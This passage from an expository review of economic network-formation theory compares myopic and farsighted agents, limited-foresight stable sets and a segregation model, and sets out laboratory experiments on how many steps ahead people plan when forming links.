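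When K = 1, this gives the myopic prediction, which consists of the pairwise stable networks and any networks that myopic agents would cycle through forever.

In an example by Herings and colleagues, three agents each pay 1 per link, and each receives 3 once all three links exist. Links bring no benefit before then, so each agent nets 0 in the empty network and 1 in the complete one, while anyone with links in between makes a loss. Starting from the empty network, agents who look one or two steps ahead see only costs, so the empty network is stable as well as the complete one. Agents who look three steps ahead (K = 3) can see the reward, so only the complete network is stable.

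With n agents, the horizon has to cover all n(n − 1)/2 links, or 6 steps for four agents and 45 for ten. Ten agents who look 44 steps ahead are no better off than myopic ones, since the predicted density is still either 0 or 1.

How much foresight agents need depends on which networks give them high payoffs. In the earlier example with three firms, two projects earned each firm 1. A horizon of two steps is enough there, because the firms build two links to get that payoff and the third link is then worth adding for its immediate benefit. In a model of criminal networks by Antoni Calvó-Armengol and Yves Zenou, Herings and colleagues find that with n criminals, a horizon of n − 1 steps makes the complete network the only prediction. For ten criminals, this means a horizon of 9 steps, although the complete network has 45 links.

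A longer horizon can also destabilise a network that a shorter one protects. The table shows part of another of their examples.

| Links | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1–2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2–3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1–2 and 2–3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Everyone would do better with the link 1–2 than with the link 2–3, but a myopic agent 1 cuts her link to raise her payoff to 5. Agents 2 and 3 then link, which leaves her with a payoff of 1. With a horizon of K = 2, she foresees this and keeps her link. At K = 3, she can see past the link 2–3, which is not in the stable set, so it no longer counts as a threat and she cuts. From K = 4 on, she also foresees that agent 2 would link to her again and drop agent 3, returning her payoff to 4, so she has nothing to gain by cutting. The link 2–3 is stable on its own at every K. Both networks have one link, so the horizon affects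 who is linked but leaves density at 0.33.

When payoffs have no ties, the myopic prediction contains a stable set for every horizon K, so looking further ahead cannot eliminate all the networks in that prediction. Four myopic co-authors always end up in the complete network, so that network is stable however far ahead they look, though sparser networks may be stable too.

Having several stable sets at the same K makes the concept harder to use for prediction. *Network stability under limited foresight* (Herings and Khan, 2025) lets agents differ in how far they look ahead and defines a stable set that always exists and is unique. Agents who keep adding and cutting links always end up in it. The set can change with the agents' foresight, but whether its networks become denser still depends on the payoffs.

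Agents might also consider only networks that resemble the present one. De Callataÿ, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch (2024), in *Local farsightedness in network formation*, call a network local-k farsightedly consistent if, whenever a network within k link changes defeats it, it defeats that network in return. In the three-agent example where only the complete network gives agents a positive payoff, the empty network is consistent for k = 1 and k = 2, because no network that close gives anyone more than zero. At k = 3 agents also consider the complete network, so density can rise from 0 to 1, although the definition itself doesn't favour dense networks.

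### Time left to play, and optimism

In the model of Grabisch and colleagues, the number of remaining stages limits how long agents have to recover the cost of a link. In the version where agents receive a new budget of time at every stage, a link costs each of its two agents 0.5 once, and they then decide how much time to give it. In their example with three agents, agent 1 gets 5.12 per stage if she is linked only to agent 2, and 5.45 if she is also linked to agent 3. The gain of 0.33 per stage is too small to cover the cost of the second link in one stage, but it is enough over two.

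Starting with no links, the agents therefore form one link if one stage remains and two links if two or three remain. The second link raises density from 0.33 to 0.67 and leaves clustering at zero. A link between agents 2 and 3 would complete the triangle, but it would raise agent 3's payoff by only 0.07 per stage, so three stages are too few for the gain to offset what agent 3 loses by forming the link.

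The denser network is slightly worse for the group. The total payoff per stage, before subtracting the cost of forming links, is 9.80 with one link and 9.78 with two. Agent 2's payoff falls because agent 1 now has less time for her.

Agents may also be unsure what others will decide. According to Grabisch and colleagues, *Optimism leads to optimality* (Péter Bayer and Ani Guerdjikova, 2024) studies this under ambiguity, meaning uncertainty without known probabilities, when links need both agents' consent. A simple example shows why optimism could matter. Suppose a link forms only if two agents name each other, naming someone reduces an agent's payoff by 1, and a link adds 10. An agent who gives a weight of more than 0.1 to being named in return will name others, even if nobody has done so before. If everyone is that optimistic, the empty network can't last, and density rises even though nobody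 anticipates later links.

### When only some agents look ahead

*Network formation with myopic and farsighted players* (Luo, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch, 2020) divides the population into myopic and foresighted agents. On a myopic-farsighted improving path, a myopic agent compares the current network with the next one, and a foresighted agent compares it with the final network on the path. Foresighted agents know who is myopic, while myopic agents act as though everyone is myopic. A myopic-farsighted stable set is a von Neumann–Morgenstern farsightedly stable set defined using these paths. No such path leads from one network in the set to another, and every network outside the set has a path leading into it.

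A single foresighted agent can change the outcome. In the earlier circle A–B–C–D with f = 10, δ = 0.5 and c = 6, everyone gets 13 and four myopic agents would stay. If D is foresighted, she knows she could get 14 as an outer agent in a star. She cuts both her links, which leaves the chain A–B–C and temporarily reduces her payoff to zero. She then links to B, who accepts because her payoff rises from 8 to 12. This forms the efficient star with the myopic B as its hub, although B's payoff of 12 is lower than the 13 she got in the circle. Density falls from 0.67 to 0.50.

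Luo and colleagues prove that in the connections model, at link costs between δ − δ² and δ, the stars with a myopic hub form the only stable set if there are enough foresighted agents. Whatever the population size, the number needed is at most 1 + 1/(1 − δ), which is 3 for δ = 0.5 and 11 for δ = 0.9. Two are enough if the cost is also below δ − δ³, and one is enough if at most three agents are myopic.

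The threshold comes from how foresighted agents recruit myopic ones. The foresighted agents first form a star among themselves, and their hub then offers links to myopic agents. A myopic agent already two steps from the hub accepts only if the direct link brings enough agents one step closer to her. Once everyone has joined, the foresighted hub cuts all her links so that the agents can build a new star around a myopic agent.

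As on other farsighted paths, agents may have better moves than those prescribed, which Luo and colleagues acknowledge. The result also does not cover stars at costs above δ, because a myopic hub would cut her links. Within its range, it gives a sharper prediction than models with only myopic or only foresighted agents, which also allow circles of four agents at costs below δ − δ³. If the myopic hub later becomes foresighted, she leaves, and another myopic agent takes her place.

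Foresight adds links when agents benefit only from links to well-connected people. Suppose ten agents gain from a link only if the other person has at least four links, and gain more the more links she has. Four foresighted agents can link to one another, giving them three links each. One more link brings any of them to four, so the myopic agents now want to join, and everyone ends up in the complete network. If only three agents are foresighted, the empty network is also stable, as is any clique of five or more with everyone else isolated. Adding a fourth foresighted agent can therefore raise density from 0 to 1.

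If all agents always get the same payoff, making more of them foresighted can only remove networks from the prediction, until just the efficient ones remain. Something similar happens when agents care only about how many links they have. Suppose each of six agents wants exactly two links. Myopic agents can get stuck in a circle of five with one agent left out, since nobody in the circle wants a third link. If all six are foresighted, everyone gets two links and density rises from 0.33 to 0.40. They may form one circle or two triangles, so average local clustering can be either 0 or 1.

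When agents are harmed by other agents' links, myopic and foresighted agents may separate. In an example with ten agents, a link to someone with d links is worth (1/2)^d, and links cost almost nothing. The table shows a stable network for each of three populations, with payoffs that leave out the link cost.

| Population | Network | Density | Average local clustering | Payoff of each myopic agent | Payoff of each foresighted agent |
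|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 myopic | Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.02 | |
| 6 myopic, 4 foresighted | Clique of six, two pairs | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 10 foresighted | Five pairs | 0.11 | 0 | | 0.50 |

The myopic agents want to link to the foresighted ones, who refuse because they could lose their partner if they formed a second link. The myopic agents do better too, because each now has neighbours with five links instead of nine.

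A mixed population can sustain a network that neither kind of agent would sustain alone. In another example by Luo and colleagues, four agents get 8 each with no links and 9 each in the complete network. In a chain of four, the middle agents get 8 and the end agents get 5. Most other networks are worse, but the end agents in a chain of three get 9. Four myopic agents end up with a density of 0 or 1, and four foresighted agents end up with a density of 1.

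If the two middle agents are foresighted and the two at the ends are myopic, the chain is also stable, with a density of 0.50. A myopic middle agent would cut her link to the end agent to raise her payoff from 8 to 9. A foresighted one knows that the remaining chain would then break up, returning her payoff to 8. The complete network can't form because the myopic agents won't accept links that initially lower their payoffs.

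### Two communities

Luo, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch (2024), in *Destabilizing segregation in friendship networks with farsighted agents*, add foresight to a friendship model by Joan de Martí and Yves Zenou. People belong to a larger green or a smaller blue community and benefit from friends and friends of friends as in the connections model. A friendship within a community costs each person c. Between communities, it costs

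c + (i's exposure to her own community) × (j's exposure to his) × C

where exposure is the share of a person's other friends who come from her own community. If either of them has no friends of their own kind, the extra cost disappears.

The next table gives calculations for four possible networks of four greens and three blues, with δ = 0.5, c = 0.2 and C = 1.

| Network | Links among greens | Links among blues | Links between | Density | Average local clustering | Payoff of each green | Payoff of each blue |
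|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segregated | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0.43 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Blues assimilated | 6 | 0 | 12 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 1.80 | 1.70 |
| Greens assimilated | 0 | 3 | 12 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 1.65 | 1.80 |
| Fully integrated | 6 | 3 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 1.08 | 0.84 |

Segregation is pairwise stable here. A first friendship across the divide would bring a green 1.0, counting the blue friends she would reach through it, but it would cost her 1.2. If the greens are foresighted and the blues myopic, however, the network in which the blues are assimilated is the only stable prediction. The greens can get there as follows:

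1. They cut all their links to one another.
2. They befriend all the blues. A green without green friends doesn't face the extra cost, and neither do the blues who link to her, so they accept.
3. The greens befriend one another again, which makes every link between the communities more expensive.
4. The blues drop their links to one another to bring that cost down. The first to do so raises her payoff from 0.84 to 1.15.

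Everyone is better off than under segregation, and density doubles. But the myopic blues lose every friendship within their own community, while the foresighted greens keep theirs. Clustering falls because each green now has blue friends who aren't friends with one another. If the blues are foresighted and the greens myopic, the roles reverse.

Assimilation into the larger community doesn't require all of its members to be foresighted. Luo and colleagues show that assimilation is stable if C is high enough and the foresighted greens outnumber the blues, though fewer foresighted greens may be enough. If everyone is foresighted, segregation is never stable on its own. If C is very low, full integration is stable and efficient.

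The route above requires considerable foresight. It takes 27 link changes, and even a direct route would need 15, to form 12 links and remove 3. The greens also have to ignore their payoff of zero after the first step. Luo and colleagues suggest that a test of the model could use education as a measure of foresight, but they don't run one.

Foresight reduces the number of links when links within a community cost more than links between communities. With costs of c = 0.3 within and C = 0.1 between, seven myopic people can form a stable network of 12 links in which every green is linked to every blue and no one is linked to their own community. If at least three of the seven are foresighted and at least one is myopic, only stars with a myopic hub are stable. A star connects all seven people with six links, so density falls from 0.57 to 0.29.

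## What laboratory experiments show about how far people look ahead

In a laboratory, researchers set the payoff of every network, so they can tell someone who accepts a link at a loss from someone who just likes the person she met. Two teams designed experiments to separate myopic from foresighted choices, one by testing whether people build networks that myopic agents would never begin, and the other by testing whether people keep networks that myopic agents would leave.

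### Building what myopic agents would not

In *Limited farsightedness in network formation*, Kirchsteiger, Mantovani and colleagues (2016) asked groups of four to build a network, starting with no links. *Essays in Forward Looking Behavior in Strategic Interactions* (Mantovani, 2012) describes the design in an earlier version of the study, which had 288 students in 72 groups.

At each stage, the computer picked one of the six possible links at random, but never the same link twice in a row. Both players had to agree to form a missing link, and either could cut an existing one. Everyone then saw the new network and its payoffs and said whether they wanted to change it. The game ended when all four were satisfied. From stage 26 on, it could also end at random, with a 20 per cent chance at each stage. Each group played three times, and players earned points only for the final network of each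 game.

There were three versions of the payoffs, named here after the network that foresighted agents would form.

| Network | Complete-network version | Triangle version | Chain version |
|---|---|---|---|
| No links | 20 each | 20 each | 20 each |
| One link | 2 for the linked players, 26 for the others | Same | Same |
| Triangle with one player left out | 12 each, 32 for the one left out | 47 each, 20 for the one left out | 12 each, 32 for the one left out |
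| Chain of four | 24 at the ends, 6 in the middle | Same | 48 at the ends, 26 in the middle |
| Complete network | 40 each | 40 each | 40 each |

Myopic players would never form a link in any version, because the first link lowers both players' payoffs from 20 to 2. But in each version they would keep the network that foresighted players are expected to form, because it is pairwise stable.

About 90 per cent of the groups moved away from the empty network. In the complete-network and triangle versions, around 70 per cent of the final games ended in the foresighted prediction and fewer than 20 per cent ended with no links. In the chain version, about 20 per cent of games ended in a chain and half ended with no links. Groups in that version formed chains almost as often as the other groups formed their predicted networks, but most of them then left the chain.

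The reason may be a move that appeals most to someone who looks about two steps ahead. In the chain A–B–C–D, B gets 26. If she cuts her link to A, her payoff drops to 9, but A and D then both gain by linking to each other. This puts B at the end of a new chain, where she gets 48. The immediate loss would stop a myopic player from cutting the link, while a player who looked much further ahead would realise that D, now in the middle, could make the same move against someone else.

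It can also fail, because after B's cut, D can raise her payoff from 9 to 26 by dropping her only link instead of forming a new one. That leaves B and C with a single link worth 2 to each. Both have an incentive to cut it, which would return the group to having no links.

Mantovani considered other explanations, but the results didn't fit them. If players cared mainly about equal payoffs, the complete-network version should have done better than the other two. If larger groups rearranged their links together, the triangle version should have done worst, because no network in it can withstand such changes. Players also weren't simply maximising the group's total payoff. About three quarters of games ended in pairwise stable networks, and the efficient network in all three versions, a triangle with the fourth player attached, isn't pairwise stable.

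Envy is harder to rule out. Payoffs are also unequal in the triangle version, but the player left out of the triangle can do little to reduce the inequality, because linking to one of the others would lower her payoff from 20 to 5 and raise all of theirs. A middle player in the chain can cut her links and start a collapse. If everyone ends up with 20, she loses 6 but eliminates a gap of 22.

### Two steps ahead, and a network six links away

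Mantovani concludes from the players' individual choices that they looked about two steps ahead. Under this method, a change is consistent with a given horizon if it lies on a farsighted improving path no longer than that horizon, and a refusal to change is consistent if no such path exists. This assumes that a foresighted player always takes a profitable path when she has one, although she might reasonably wait for a better one.

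Mantovani found similar limits in a race game, in which players take turns adding numbers to a running total and whoever reaches the final number wins a prize. When there was also a smaller prize along the way, most players worked out how to win the smaller prize before the final one. Across the three experiments in the thesis, most people could look two to four steps ahead.

That makes the success of the complete-network version surprising. The table follows one route to the complete network, using the payoffs in that version.

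| Link added | Payoffs of the two players who form it |
|---|---|
| A–B | 20 → 2 |
| C–D | 26 → 10 |
| B–C | 10 → 6 |
| A–D | 24 → 18 |
| A–C | 18 → 24 |
| B–D | 34 → 40 |

Each of the first four links lowers the payoffs of both players who form it. In this version, no farsighted improving path out of the empty network has fewer than five steps, so players who looked only two steps ahead would have had no reason to form the first link.

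The rules probably explain this. Players were not paid for intermediate networks, and any one dissatisfied player could keep the game going until at least stage 26. They could therefore experiment with early links that lowered their payoffs without reducing their final earnings, as long as the group later did better. They also knew from the start that the complete network would give everyone 40, and Mantovani acknowledges that it may have attracted them simply because it is complete. A horizon of two steps is thus a better explanation of which networks people left than of which ones they reached.

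The chain version also changed the researchers' conclusions. In their 2011 working paper, Mantovani and colleagues reported support for farsighted stability and wrote that their results "strongly reject the idea of myopic behavior". They had then run only the complete-network sessions, in June 2010, and did not run the triangle and chain sessions until 2012. In the published article, Kirchsteiger and colleagues reject both extremes. They conclude that a network, whether myopically or farsightedly stable, does not emerge if players who look a little way ahead would leave it.

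### Keeping what myopic agents would leave

Every foresighted prediction in that experiment was also pairwise stable, so the experiment couldn't show whether foresighted agents would keep a network that myopic agents would break up. Teteryatnikova and Tremewan (2019) tested this with groups of three in *Myopic and farsighted stability in network formation games*.

The 144 subjects played 20 rounds of 30 seconds each, with new partners every round. Each round started from a randomly chosen network. Players could offer, accept or cut links at any time by clicking on each other, and they earned points every second according to the current network. Half of the subjects played Game I and the other half Game II, which differ only in the payoffs for two links.

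| Network | Points per second in Game I | Points per second in Game II |
|---|---|---|
| One link | 30 for each linked player, 6 for the third | Same |
| Two links | 32 in the middle, 17 at the ends | 18 in the middle, 24 at the ends |
| Three links | 22 each | 22 each |

The total payoff is 66 in each of these networks, so players had no reason to prefer one of them for the group's sake. The empty network paid very little, and groups seldom stayed in it for more than two seconds.

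In Game I, myopic players end up in the complete network. If A and B are linked, A can raise her payoff from 30 to 32 by also linking to C. B and C then gain by linking to each other, and everyone gets 22. A foresighted A expects this and turns C down, so the network with only the A–B link is also stable.

In Game II, a network with a single link is pairwise stable, but the complete network is not. A player in the complete network can raise her payoff from 22 to 24 by cutting a link. The player still linked to both others then gets only 18 and wants to drop one of them. If she drops the player who made the first cut, that player's payoff falls to 6, but if she drops the other, it rises to 30. A player in the complete network will therefore cut a link if she is optimistic and keep it if she is cautious.

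The next table shows how likely each network was to last from one second's payment to the next.

| Network | Game I: who would keep it | Game I: chance of lasting | Game II: who would keep it | Game II: chance of lasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One link | Foresighted players | 0.68 | Myopic and foresighted players | 0.89 |
| Two links | Hardly anyone | 0.45 | Hardly anyone | 0.52 |
| Three links | Myopic and foresighted players | 0.92 | Cautious foresighted players | 0.79 |

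The pairwise stable networks lasted longest, followed by the networks that only foresight supports, which lasted much longer than those with two links. The pairwise stable networks and those that only foresight supports were both significantly more likely than not to survive another second. Teteryatnikova and Tremewan conclude that pairwise stability identifies the most stable networks and that cautious farsighted concepts are better for finding every network that might last.

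This support for caution depends on a lenient standard for how likely a network must be to survive each second. Two cautious concepts identify exactly the networks that meet the standard if the required chance is between 0.5 and 0.56, but a network with a 0.5 chance lasts only two seconds on average. Pairwise stability identifies exactly the right networks if the required chance is between 0.70 and 0.84. Each of the two networks that only foresight supports lasted 15 seconds or more about 40 times, compared with about 250 times for each pairwise stable network.

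Results also varied widely between sets of nine people who played only among themselves, which the averages don't show. In Game I, the chance that a single link would last another second ranged from 0.40 in one set to 0.91 in two others. For the complete network in Game II, it ranged from 0.39 to 0.92.

Experience seems to have helped players see the value of keeping a single link. The chance that such a link would last in Game I rose from 0.63 in the first ten rounds to 0.74 in the last ten. Players had many chances to learn why it was worth keeping. Someone who took on a second partner gained 2 points per second, but networks with two links lasted only 1.4 seconds on average. They turned into complete networks about twice as often as they went back to a single link. In a complete network, which lasted nearly seven seconds on average, she got 8 points per second less than she had with a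 single link.

Caution was also the better choice in Game II. When a complete network lost two links in succession, the player who cut the first link was in the remaining pair only 45 per cent of the time. Her average payoff with one link left was therefore about 17, compared with the 22 she had given up.

Teteryatnikova and Tremewan found no sign that players kept the complete network because it was fair. They couldn't tell whether players punished each other, because a middle player who dropped the person who had cut the first link may have been retaliating or choosing at random. Threats could have sustained any of the eight possible networks, since each can last for at least 29 of the 30 seconds in some equilibrium. Song and van der Schaar's folk-theorem result doesn't narrow the prediction either.

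### Other groups and other games

Juan Carrillo and Arya Gaduh (2012) studied groups of six in *The strategic formation of networks*. The groups tended to reach a pairwise-Nash stable network when one existed. This is a pairwise stable network in which nobody gains by cutting several links at once. Most individual choices were myopic. When two such networks existed, groups often coordinated on the one with higher payoffs.

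Choosing the better of two stable networks can look like foresight, and players may need some foresight to reach it. But groups don't always end up in the better network. In Mantovani's chain version, the chain and the network with no links are both pairwise-Nash stable, and everyone gets more in the chain, yet half the games ended with no links.

Dennie van Dolder and Vincent Buskens paid players at regular intervals, as Teteryatnikova and Tremewan did. Teteryatnikova and Tremewan say that groups in van Dolder and Buskens's experiment often left one pairwise stable network when they could eventually form a more efficient one. Pairwise stability also predicted outcomes well in an experiment on research alliances by Anthony Ziegelmeyer and Katinka Pantz. However, Mantovani points out that the pairwise stable networks there were farsightedly stable too, so the result doesn't favour either myopic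 or farsighted reasoning.

Berninghaus, Ehrhart and Ott (2012), in *Forward-looking behavior in Hawk–Dove games in endogenous networks*, combined linking with a Hawk–Dove game. Each player chose to act as either a hawk or a dove towards all her partners, and could change her action and her links at any moment. A hawk does well against a dove, but two hawks do badly against each other. Players could form links without the other person's consent, and whoever set up a link paid for it.

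Berninghaus and co-authors expected players to follow norms about who should pay, and to consider how others would change their links in response to a new action, which they called the anticipatory better-reply rule. According to *Myopically Forward-Looking Agents in a Network Formation Game*, players seemed to think further ahead than a static Nash equilibrium assumes. This foresight about how one's behaviour affects one's links differs from accepting a link at a loss because other links will follow.

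Repetition may also explain such results. *Myopic behavior and overall utility maximization*, by Berninghaus, Schosser and Vogt, shows that repeating a Hawk–Dove game with linking a fixed number of times adds equilibria with efficient play. Behaviour that looks inconsistent with equilibrium in a single round may therefore be consistent with equilibrium in the whole game. In *Essays on Network Formation and Farsighted Behavior*, Dekel (2023) develops a new concept of foresight and adds another laboratory test of myopic and farsighted concepts.

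### Why the results differ

The experiments gave players different reasons to look ahead. In Kirchsteiger and colleagues' games, only the final network counted. In farsighted improving paths, payoffs along the way don't count either. Players therefore lost no points by temporarily trying a move, whether it was useful or harmful. Groups could accept four links that lowered payoffs on the way to the complete network, and a middle player in a chain could give up 17 points for a few stages in the hope of gaining 22.

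In Teteryatnikova and Tremewan's games, players' points depended on the network at every second of play. A player who tried something new did worse at once if it went wrong, and a myopic player who took an immediate gain could keep the points she earned before others reacted. That should favour pairwise stable networks. It may also explain why one of the two successful cautious concepts, which Teteryatnikova had proposed earlier, takes account of payoffs along the way.

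The experiments also differed in how much practice players got. Kirchsteiger and colleagues' groups played three games with the same partners, so they could learn about each other but had little time to learn the game. Players in the three-person experiment had 20 rounds, and the networks that require foresight became more durable in the later rounds. There was no such improvement in the chain version, where about 20 per cent of games ended in a chain in each of the three repetitions.

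In both experiments, a player who regretted adding a link could cut it alone, but one who regretted cutting a link needed her former partner's consent to restore it. Trying out an extra link was therefore safer than trying out a cut, unless others reacted before she could reverse it. Players face this risk in Game I. Once B and C have linked, A can't return to her pair with B by dropping C, because B would still be linked to both of them.

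The number of players limits what each experiment can show about how far ahead people look. The stable networks in the three-person games are at most two steps apart, so Teteryatnikova and Tremewan could not distinguish players who looked two steps ahead from those who looked ten. The four-person games involve longer paths, but it is hard to distinguish looking far ahead from free experimentation in those games.

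A horizon of two to four steps would be enough for some of the theoretical examples, such as the five-agent circle with a link cost of 0.55, where B's first link brings a net benefit when the third link forms. It would be too short for Luo and colleagues' model of two communities, where the route to assimilation takes at least 15 link changes.

### What the networks looked like

The researchers who tested foresight in groups of three and four studied which networks formed or lasted. They did not study density or clustering, but both can be calculated from the shapes of the networks. Each pair of figures in the table gives density, then average local clustering. The observed figures for the three-person games are averages over all seconds played.

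| Experiment | Myopic prediction | Network that requires foresight | What groups did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four players, complete-network version | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | About 70% of final games ended as foresight predicts |
| Four players, triangle version | 0 and 0 | 0.50 and 0.75 | About 70% of final games ended as foresight predicts |
| Four players, chain version | 0 and 0 | 0.50 and 0 | About 20% of games ended as foresight predicts |
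| Three players, Game I | 1 and 1 | 0.33 and 0 | 0.80 and 0.62 on average |
| Three players, Game II | 0.33 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0.47 and 0.12 on average |

Foresight would raise density in four of these games and lower it in Game I. It would raise clustering in three, lower it in Game I and leave it at zero in the chain version. The researchers chose payoffs to produce these contrasts, so the number of games on each side doesn't show which effect is more common outside the laboratory. In the two three-person games, changing only the payoffs for two links, which hardly ever last, is enough to turn the network that needs foresight from the sparser one into the denser one.

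The three-person averages also reflect the starting networks. A quarter of the rounds began with the complete network and a quarter with no links, so some of the density and clustering existed before anyone made a choice.

Groups this small can't reproduce the combination of low density and high clustering that Song and van der Schaar tried to explain. With three people, clustering stays at zero unless every possible link forms, because only the complete network contains a triangle. Four people can form 11 different shapes of network, but a triangle still requires three of the six possible links.

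Looking ahead also becomes much harder as groups grow. Four people have six links they could change, which gives 36 sequences of two changes. For 1,000 people, there are about 250 billion. Morbitzer and colleagues argue that limited foresight can still apply to large networks, and people might manage it by considering only the links around them. Experiments with groups of three to six people can't test this.

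Choi, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence on Group Size Effects in Network Formation Games*, compared small groups with large ones. Both formed sparse networks in which people were only a few steps apart, and efficiency stayed high. A rule that combines myopic best responses with a tendency to link to the most connected player accounted well for players' choices. Such a rule can create a hub even if nobody anticipates later links. This may help explain how large groups connect efficiently even though myopic agents who meet at random almost never form a star.
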